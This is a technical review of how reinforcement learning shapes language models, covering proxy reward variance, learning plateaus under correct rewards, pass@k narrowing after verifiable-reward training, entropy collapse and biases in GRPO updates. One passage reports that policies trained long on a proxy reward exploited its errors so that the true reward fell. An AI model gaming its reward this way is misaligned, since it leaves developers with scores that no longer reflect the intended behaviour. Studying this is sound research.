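The main experiment compares learning speeds when the ground truth is available. Human ratings are expensive, so Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the ground truth. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model that they first fine-tuned on example answers. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with ranked answers.

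They trained five proxy reward models on preferences that followed ArmoRM's scores. Pythia itself wrote the answers for a share of the training prompts, ranging from 100% down to 0% across the five models, and the answers for the rest came from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was a modified copy of ArmoRM with the same rankings but lower variance. The researchers also trained the policy on ArmoRM itself. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training the policy.

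| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Ranking accuracy on Pythia's answers | Ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Low-variance copy of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
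| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

All five proxies had a higher reward variance than the ground truth. On the common scale, each reward has a total variance of 1 over all sampled answers to all prompts. A reward variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of ArmoRM's variation was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, e.g. because some prompts tend to get better answers than others, and this doesn't help a policy learn which answer to a given prompt is better.

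In the first couple of epochs (an epoch here is a fixed number of updates), training on a proxy increased the ground truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself. The low-variance copy ranked answers perfectly but did significantly worse than the less accurate proxies. After one epoch, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in ground truth reward. Ranking accuracy correlated negatively with the increase in ground truth reward, at −0.28 on Pythia's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. The best predictor of that increase was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

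The early lead did not last. With enough training on a proxy, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM, and it sometimes fell because the policy exploited the proxy's errors. Training on the accurate rewards also reached a given ground truth reward with less drift from the starting model. Higher variance therefore made early training faster but led to more drift and a lower maximum ground truth reward.

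These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was artificially given perfect accuracy and very low variance. That model alone lowers the correlation with accuracy, and Razin and colleagues note that the sign can differ with other sets of reward models. The correlation between variance and the increase in ground truth reward was also weaker when they repeated the experiments with the smaller Pythia-1B. It was 0.41 in a direct repeat, 0.26 when they fine-tuned the starting policy on other data, and 0.39 with a different model as the ground truth. The correlation between variance and the increase in training reward was higher, at 0.94, 0.66 and 0.89 respectively. The experiments therefore support the claim that variance affects how fast a policy raises the reward it trains on, but how much the ground truth reward rises as a result also depends on accuracy.

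The way the low-variance copy was made limits what one can conclude from it. The researchers multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, so those prompts contributed almost nothing to training. They used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer with the others to the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, which would almost completely cancel the factor of 0.001. If one answer in a group of eight is slightly better than seven equal ones, its advantage is about +2.65 whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.0002. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help when good answers are rare, because most groups then contain none. It also amplifies noise. If a reward model's small score differences are mostly errors, GRPO turns them into full-sized updates. Multiplying all rewards by a constant is not a solution either, since it did not change the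 trends in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues.

### How a mediocre answer holds back the best one

The starting policy's reward variance describes the slope only at the start of training. A policy may begin on a steep slope and later reach a flat region because training has concentrated it on an answer that is good but not the best. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed how this happens with a correct reward.

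In their simplest case, the policy answers a single prompt and each answer has its own logit z(y). Under exact gradient training, the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,z(y)=\pi(y)\,A(y)$$

where A(y) is the answer's advantage. An answer that is already likely therefore gains faster than a better but rarer one, unless the better one's advantage is larger by the same factor. Probabilities must sum to 1, so an answer whose logit grows can still become less likely if another logit grows faster:

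$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\pi(y)=\pi(y)\Big[\pi(y)A(y)-\sum_{z}\pi(z)^2A(z)\Big]$$

Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 0.001, a mediocre answer has reward 0.8 and probability 0.1, and each of 899 bad answers has reward −1 and probability 0.001. The average reward is 0.001 + 0.08 − 0.899 = −0.818. The table shows one update with a step size of 1.

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
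|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.00100 | 1.818 | +0.0018 | 0.00098 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.10000 | 1.618 | +0.1618 | 0.11555 |
| Each bad answer | −1 | 0.00100 | −0.182 | −0.0002 | 0.00098 |

The best answer has the largest advantage, but the mediocre answer's logit grows 89 times faster than the best answer's. The average reward rises from −0.818 to about −0.790, so training appears to be working, but the best answer loses about 1.5% of its probability, almost as much as a bad answer does.

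After 600 steps of this calculation, the mediocre answer has a probability of about 99.9% and the best answer about one in a million. The average reward is just under 0.8 and hardly changes, and the reward variance has fallen from 0.295 to about 0.003. The best answer still has a positive advantage, but the update multiplies that advantage by the answer's probability, which is now about one in a million.

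Now suppose the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The best answer then gains probability from the first step and has more than 99% after 600 steps, so training is far more successful than under the correct reward. The starting variance, however, is only 0.004 under the wrong reward and 0.295 under the correct one. Shang and colleagues point out the same pattern in their general result, where the correct reward has the higher variance at the start and learning slows because the variance collapses during training. Measuring the variance only before training would therefore give a misleading forecast here.

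### What the theorem assumes

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Let π₀ be the starting probability of the best answer. With the correct reward, the time needed to come close to the best possible score is at least of the order of

$$\pi_0^{-14/13}$$

If a proxy differs from the accurate reward only in giving the mediocre answer the lowest reward, the time is at most on the order of 1/π₀. The difference between the two times grows without limit as π₀ approaches zero.

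The proof shows that the best answer's probability keeps falling until the mediocre answer has nearly all the probability. The gradient is then so small that leaving this region takes a long time.

The exponents are close together, so the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly. If the best answer starts a thousand times rarer, this guaranteed ratio rises by a factor of only about 1.7. The actual delay can be much longer than the guarantee, as the example with 899 bad answers suggests.

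The theorem also holds only under strict conditions. There must be one best answer, one mediocre answer, and others that are all equally bad. The best answer must start out very rare, and the bad answers together must have only a small share of the probability. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer must start below about one in a million and the bad answers must share between 4% and 8%, which leaves more than 90% for the mediocre answer. The theorem doesn't cover the worked example, where the mediocre answer starts at 10%, although the same equations apply.

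Shang and colleagues also simulated cases outside these conditions. With five possible answers, the mediocre answer started at 50% probability and the best one at 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy still concentrated on the mediocre answer first, and the delay was longer when the best answer started rarer. The same thing happened when they replaced exact gradients with estimates from sampled answers.

In a real network, the answers' logits are not independent, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the logits of others. Shang and colleagues model this with a vector of features for each answer. If the best and the mediocre answer have similar features, rewarding the mediocre one also raises the logit of the best one, and the delay may disappear. If the features are extremely similar, the policy may need the reward for the mediocre answer in order to reach the best one. If the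 features point in opposing directions, each update towards the mediocre answer lowers the logit of the best one, which lengthens the delay and in some cases stops the policy from ever reaching the best answer.

### Partial credit for following instructions

To look for the effect in a language model, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting rules at once, such as a rule that the response must start with a verb. They added the same two rules to thousands of UltraFeedback prompts. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each rule a response followed. The other gave 1 for following both rules and 0 otherwise. They trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 96 responses per prompt.

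When the model initially followed one rule much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier rule. Its answers then reliably earned 0.5, but answers that followed both rules remained rare. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model could learn both rules. When it initially followed the two rules about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues saw similar patterns in two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

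Whether this counts as a failure under a correct reward depends on what the designer wants. If only answers that follow both rules are useful, the all-or-nothing reward is correct and partial credit is a flawed proxy. But if following one rule is worth half as much as following both, partial credit is correct, and the policy has stalled at half the possible reward even though every answer was scored correctly.

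The all-or-nothing reward was also unreliable. In the setting where it did better than partial credit, it worked in only about half of the runs, depending on whether enough fully correct answers turned up during training. In the other half, the model learned neither rule. For some other pairs of rules, partial credit taught the model both quickly even though one was much easier at the start, and the all-or-nothing reward failed on some of these pairs. The starting probabilities are therefore only a rough guide to which reward will work better.

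This result is compatible with the Manufactoria experiments of Sun and colleagues, where partial credit made learning possible because the pass/fail reward had almost no variance at first. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiment, the model occasionally gave fully correct answers, and the danger was that training would replace them with half-correct ones. A developer who doesn't know which situation applies could track the rate of fully correct answers during training, since the average reward can rise while that rate stays flat.

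### Earlier theory of plateaus

Researchers had found slow learning under correct rewards before they applied these ideas to language models. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied policies that learn several tasks with one set of parameters. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. The reward is 1 if the action matches the situation and 0 otherwise. The policy has one parameter for each situation and a third, shared parameter that favours one action over the other in both situations. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations. Let g₁ stand for J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). Under exact gradient training, J₁ and J₂ change at the rates

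$$\dot J_1=g_1\,(2g_1-g_2),\qquad \dot J_2=g_2\,(2g_2-g_1)$$

The subtracted term in each bracket is the interference from the shared parameter. If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.05, J₁ rises at a rate of about 0.113 while J₂ falls at a rate of about 0.007. The policy gets better at the first situation and worse at the second until J₁ has nearly reached its maximum. The interference then fades, but J₂ is now so small that it grows at a rate of only about 2J₂², so the total reward plateaus.

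A policy with the same shared parameter does not plateau in supervised learning, where the training data include the right action. The supervised gradient for each situation is proportional to 1 − J, which is largest when the policy is wrong. The policy gradient is proportional to J(1 − J), so it is tiny when the policy is nearly always wrong. The extra factor of J arises because a policy that rarely acts correctly rarely receives a reward to learn from.

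In simulations by Schaul and colleagues, about 20% of runs hit a plateau where the expected reward grew at a rate of 0.00001 or less. The plateaus disappeared either when they gave each situation its own parameters or when the policy learned from uniformly random actions instead of its own. With eight situations, each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before.

In this example, success in one situation holds back success in another, whereas in the analysis by Shang and colleagues, answers to the same prompt compete. In both cases, behaviour that is already common gets most of the update, and a rare successful behaviour becomes rarer before training can make it more common.

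Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved how bad the delay can become in tasks with many steps. They constructed a task with at most three actions in each state. The policy starts by choosing uniformly at random, training starts from all states equally often, and the algorithm knows the exact gradient. The number of updates it needs to come within 0.07 of the best average value can still be at least

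$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It appears in an exponent of an exponent, so the time quickly exceeds any possible budget.

The task links its main states in a chain, with rewards that arrive late. If learning the right action in one state takes T updates, learning it in the state two places later takes at least on the order of T^1.5 updates. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the state two places after that takes at least about 5.6 million.

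Li and colleagues designed this task to be hard, and typical tasks may be much easier. Their result also concerns the plain form of the algorithm. Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities, avoids the exponential delay when it has exact gradients. The number of updates it needs does not depend on the number of states. Razin and colleagues point out that its full form is impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Rewarding randomness in the policy's choices can also remove the delay in theory, but according to Razin and colleagues, it often brings no noticeable gain in language generation, where the number of possible outputs is very large.

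### Delay or permanent failure

Agarwal and colleagues proved that policy gradient training eventually reaches the best policy when policies are tabular, gradients are exact and steps are suitably small. Li and colleagues later showed how long this can take. In the setting with opposing features that Shang and colleagues describe, training may not reach the best policy even with a correct reward and unlimited time.

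The theory is too optimistic about rare answers, because actual training has a fixed budget and estimates gradients from samples. Exact gradients take every possible answer into account, even one with a probability of one in a million. With 96 sampled answers per prompt, such an answer has only about a one in 10,000 chance of appearing. Once training has made the best answer this rare, a policy that could produce it at the start has the same problem as one that never could.

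The analysis may be too pessimistic in other respects. It describes plain gradient ascent, whereas the language model experiments used Adam, an optimizer that enlarges updates when gradients have recently been small. Many prompts also have many good answers, and the policy needs to find only one. No experiment has measured how often a large language model settles on mediocre answers under a reward known to be correct. The experiments on preferences used another reward model as the ground truth, and their policies had at most about 3 billion parameters.

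## How reinforcement learning narrows what a language model can solve

Training can raise a model's average score while the model stops finding correct answers it used to find occasionally. This loss is easy to miss because developers usually report accuracy on a single attempt. It shows up when the model gets many attempts at each problem.

### One attempt or many

If a model solves problem x with probability p(x) on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p(x))^k. The measure pass@k is the average chance of at least one success:

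$$\mathrm{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-p(x))^k\big]$$

With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 4%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.2%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k before training | 27.0% | 54.4% | 74.0% | 99.2% |
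| pass@k after training | 45.1% | 50.4% | 51.6% | 59.1% |

On a single attempt, the gain of 40 points on the first problem far outweighs the loss of 3.8 points on the second. With 100 attempts, both versions of the model are practically certain to solve the first problem, so the comparison depends on the second. This can happen even if the reward was 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one.

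Zhou calls the reversal pass@k inversion. If training raised p(x) on every problem, pass@k would rise for every k, so an inversion means the model has become worse at some problems. This matters most where a program, such as a proof checker or a set of tests, can recognize a correct answer, because a developer can then sample 100 answers and keep one that passes.

### Curves that cross

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks (RLVR). The mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school problems (GSM8K) to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The study also tested two pairs of coding models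 and one pair that solves mathematical problems with pictures. Other groups had released most of the trained models. Each model had up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Two models known for their high scores on AIME24 also lost a large early lead as the number of attempts grew. The coding and picture problems showed the same pattern.

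Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from the competition dataset Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
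| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the rise in pass@1 on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, while most of the fall in pass@256 came later. From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 rose by another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

Three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly beat the base model's 69.1% at k = 256 on the Omni-MATH test problems. All six beat it on MATH500, where the base model already reached 96.2%. These differences are small, since 0.1 points on 821 problems is about one problem, but so is GRPO's deficit of 0.8 points at step 150. Its deficit of 5.2 points at step 450 is about 43 problems and is harder to attribute to chance.

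Comparing which problems each model solved gives more direct evidence. On AIME24, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved, and failed on four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training adds no new solutions and makes the model more likely to produce ones it could already produce. As further support, they found that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

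Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, scored clearly above its base model at all values of k, probably because DeepSeek-R1's solutions include reasoning that the base model would almost never have sampled. However, the distilled model and the reinforcement-trained one also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

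### Ability or lucky guesses

A base model could also win at large k by luck, because every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the numbers were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. When they removed the AIME24 problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly without writing any reasoning, the curves for the remaining 18 showed a similar trend. The coding results are probably the strongest evidence against lucky guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full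 set of tests by luck.

Wen and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, using a stricter measure called CoT-pass@k. It counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version under ordinary pass@k, but the trained version stayed ahead under CoT-pass@k at values of k up to 1,024. They also argue that rewarding only the answer favours sound reasoning as long as it leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

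Yue and colleagues read the solutions themselves but covered only a few dozen problems, whereas an automatic judge can cover far more but may accept flawed reasoning or reject sound reasoning. The two checks also examined different models. For short numerical answers, a crossing at several hundred attempts is therefore weak evidence about ability unless someone has checked the reasoning. Wen and colleagues' objection does not explain the crossings in coding.

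### Entropy collapse

One possible cause of the narrowing is that training makes the model's output less random. Entropy measures this randomness. If the policy gives each possible next token a the probability π(a), its entropy is

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

A policy's entropy is zero when it is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families on mathematics and code, with no term in the training objective to preserve entropy. In every run, the average entropy per token dropped sharply at first and then declined towards zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Accuracy rose just as quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy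 and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

A simple formula fitted the relation between validation accuracy R and entropy H:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The researchers fitted the constants a and b for each model and dataset. Under the formula, accuracy cannot exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. A model whose entropy falls from 1 to 0.1 has made about 94% of the gain that the formula allows. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants on the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve for one model, so the researchers interpret a and b as properties of the model and its data.

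The fall in entropy follows from the rule that an update changes each logit in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage A(a). For a tabular policy, one step of size η changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when likely options also tend to have high advantages. Rewarding an option that is already likely concentrates the policy further, while rewarding a rare one spreads it out. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the threshold between these two effects for an update to a single token. Rewarding the token lowers the entropy H if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises it if the probability is below. The threshold is about 37% when H = 1. In an experiment by Cui and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance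 stayed positive throughout training and was highest on the easiest prompts.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the formula describes these training runs, not reinforcement learning in general. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy then stayed near that level, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. Across training, the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 ranged from +0.59 on one mathematics benchmark to −0.32 on an instruction-following test.

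Entropy collapse also depends on how GRPO limits, or clips, its updates. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping the updates for good answers lowers entropy, while clipping those for bad answers raises it. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy no longer collapsed. They also found that making more updates on each batch raised the training reward but lowered average pass@64.

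Low entropy does not fully explain why the curves cross. When Yue and colleagues made an RL-trained model's output random enough to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling more randomly helps little if training has made the steps to a particular solution very unlikely.

### Rare answers that disappear before training samples them

Zhou attributes the inversion to small samples. If training used the exact average reward, with a penalty for leaving the base model, it would make any correct answer more likely, however rare. A policy that is correct with probability w would reach the probability

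$$\frac{w\,e^{\beta}}{w\,e^{\beta}+1-w}$$

where β here is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. This is larger than w for every positive β. Actual training sees only small groups of answers, so updates from other prompts can make a rare correct answer rarer before any group contains it.

The theory predicts that the losses fall mainly on what Zhou calls boundary prompts. The base model solves these in under 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving them at least once in 256 attempts, which implies a success rate above about 0.2%. The model should lose little on easy prompts, because groups of attempts often contain a success, and it can't get worse on impossible prompts because the base model never solves them.

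Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH with GRPO for 1,000 updates, in three runs. On 3,000 problems, pass@256 for the boundary prompts fell by an average of 39 points, and the entropy on these prompts fell to 19% of its original level. The model gained almost no correct answers on impossible prompts. These results fit the prediction, although Zhou did not follow individual answers through training to see when they disappeared.

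Zhou's numbers also have problems. Zhou presents all results as direct measurements, but the scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, at both k = 1 and k = 256 on both Omni-MATH and MATH500. Yue and colleagues' GRPO scores come from step 150, while Zhou's come from update 1,000. Separate training runs with random sampling would rarely agree so exactly. Zhou also counts 654 lost problems among the boundary prompts but only 201 among all prompts, which is impossible if both counts cover the same set of problems. The mechanism is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it until someone repeats it.

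### A trade-off between fixed strategies

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a mathematical argument that does not depend on small samples. In Liu's model, a policy has a fixed list of solution strategies and chooses strategy j with probability w_j. Strategy j solves problem x with a fixed probability q_xj, so the policy solves the problem with probability

$$p(x)=\sum_j w_j\,q_{xj}$$

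Training shifts weight towards strategies that do well on average. If f_j is the average success rate of strategy j over all problems, then after training time τ its weight is proportional to

$$w_j(0)\,e^{\tau f_j}$$

The main theorem assumes that each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can. The policy's weights on the strategies must sum to 1, so raising one weight means lowering another, which reduces the success rate on problems that only the strategy that lost weight can solve. Every update that raises pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on some problem.

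To show that this loss makes the pass@k curves cross, Liu also assumes that only strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1 can solve the hardest problems. These strategies all lose weight, so the base model must have the higher pass@k when k is large enough. If a more successful strategy can also solve the hardest problems, the curves need not cross.

The first assumption requires more than each strategy being the best one for some problem. Liu gives an example with three strategies, each the best on one of three problems. Moving weight from two of the strategies to the third, which does nearly as well on their problems, raises the success rate on two problems and leaves it unchanged on the other.

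The model also rules out new abilities by construction. Its list of strategies and their success rates q_xj are fixed, so training cannot discover a strategy, combine two into a third, or make the policy better at carrying one out, for instance by reducing arithmetic mistakes. The weights are the same for all problems, so the policy cannot learn to use one method for geometry and another for algebra. Liu proves that if each problem had its own policy and training used exact gradients, no problem's success rate would fall. How far the trade-off applies to a language model therefore depends on how well it can tell problems apart, which the theorem doesn't cover.

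Liu's claim that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" follows from the theorem's assumptions and is not a finding about language models. The paper's only real example is Zhou's results for Qwen2.5-7B, which have the problems described above. Still, the theorem gives a reason to expect narrowing when training mostly shifts a model between habits it applies to all problems alike.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

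*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, tested whether the inversion appears because most experiments are too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with a recent version so that learning could continue. On some tasks, the trained model often succeeded where the base model failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. But pass@k at large k still fell on some mathematics benchmarks where the base model already did well with many attempts, so a training run that extends a model's range in one area can narrow it in another.

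Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied the question on tasks the model could not have seen before. They invented functions that rearrange or change strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and first taught a model each function separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model could then solve problems with longer chains of functions than it had trained on. Training only on single functions did not have this effect, nor did imitating correct solutions to the same combined problems. Sun and colleagues found similar evidence in experiments with invented programming puzzles.

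The base model might have found these solutions with many more attempts, but on long tasks the difference between strengthening an old ability and adding a new one is less clear. In the 20-choice task, raising the chance of each right choice from 50% to 95% increases the success rate from about one in a million to 36%. Before training, the policy already made each choice correctly half the time, but a pass@k test with 1,024 attempts would have had only about a 0.1% chance of finding the full sequence.

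The evidence therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. But that evidence comes from the fairly short training runs that Yue and colleagues examined, and the claim does not hold in general. In 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems such as the local smoothing conjecture, whose proof OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). What reinforcement learning contributed cannot be determined from the proof alone, without the same model's success rate before that training.

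### Keeping rare answers

Cui and colleagues proposed two ways to slow the loss of entropy. Both act on the few tokens with the highest covariance between probability and advantage. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes the policy for changing their probabilities. The documentation for verl, an open-source training library, reports average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks (*Recipe*, 2025). For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 38.6 with GRPO to 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it rose from 45.8 to 50.3 and 52.2, respectively. These averages do not measure whether the model can still find rare solutions when given many attempts.

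Entropy is also an unreliable target. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method still reached 71.0% on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model, even though entropy fell close to zero early in training. A model of the same size trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. *What Broke & Why* also describes a run in which Clip-Cov improved results early but did not prevent answer length from collapsing later.

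Zhou instead protects individual prompts. The method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA), samples eight answers to each training prompt from the base model. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as usual. If none is, a penalty for drifting from the base model on that prompt replaces the normal update. Averaged over three runs on the Omni-MATH test problems, PBA raised pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0% and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%, compared with GRPO. Zhou also compared PBA with simpler remedies on the set of 3,000 problems, using one run for each:

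| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, stopped at step 300 | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| Penalty for drift on all prompts | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Bonus for entropy | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| Leaving out the prompts that PBA protects | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| PBA | 28.8% | 73.2% |

If the numbers hold up, the last 700 steps of GRPO did not improve pass@1 and reduced pass@256. The benefit of a general penalty for drift is uncertain, because Yue and colleagues found that a much weaker penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. PBA cannot teach the model to solve a problem that the base model never solves. *F-GRPO* (2026) instead makes updates smaller on prompts that the model already solves most of the time.

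Evolution strategies are a different training method, which adds a little random noise to the parameters of many copies of the model, scores each copy, and moves the model's parameters towards those of the copies that did best. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with equal computation. After training on GSM8K, GRPO scored below the base model at both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 above the base model's, although GRPO gained more at pass@1. The tests stopped at 32 attempts, and several of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found appeared only with more attempts than that.

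## Biased updates and numerical errors in language model training

A training program averages, divides, clips and rounds numbers as it turns a score into a change in the parameters. Each of these operations can make the update wrong even when the score is correct.

### One score for many tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. An answer with advantage A therefore contributes

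$$A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

to the gradient, and every token gets the same A. Suppose an answer to 17 × 24 first says that 17 × 20 is 360, then corrects this to 340 and ends with 408. The update makes the mistake more likely along with the correction.

Over many answers, such errors tend to cancel. Suppose half the answers contain a certain wrong step, which lowers the chance of success from 60% to 40%. Before any division by the standard deviation, an answer with the step has an advantage of +0.5 in 40% of cases and −0.5 in 60%. The average is −0.1, so training discourages the step. But the advantage of a single answer has a standard deviation of about 0.49, and it takes about 24 such answers to reduce the noise in their mean to 0.1, the size of the effect itself. A harmless but useless step has an average advantage of zero, so its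 frequency drifts at random. If every answer in a group contains the same useless step, comparing the answers gives no information about it.

Assigning credit to individual tokens requires estimating how each one changes the chance of success. PPO usually gets this estimate from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward from a partial answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that GRPO omits the value model because training one for a language model takes a lot of computation.

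### Dividing by length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, so each token of answer i has the weight Aᵢ/|yᵢ|, where Aᵢ is the answer's advantage and |yᵢ| is its length in tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each of its tokens gets a penalty of 0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long and 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long.

The policy gradient formula does not divide by response length. Dividing has roughly the same effect as scoring the short wrong answer −0.01 and the long one −0.001, so training favours longer wrong answers. It also favours shorter right answers, because their tokens are reinforced more strongly.

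Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many took as a sign of developing reasoning skills. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained this model by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by answer length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where all sequences have the same length and the division does no harm.

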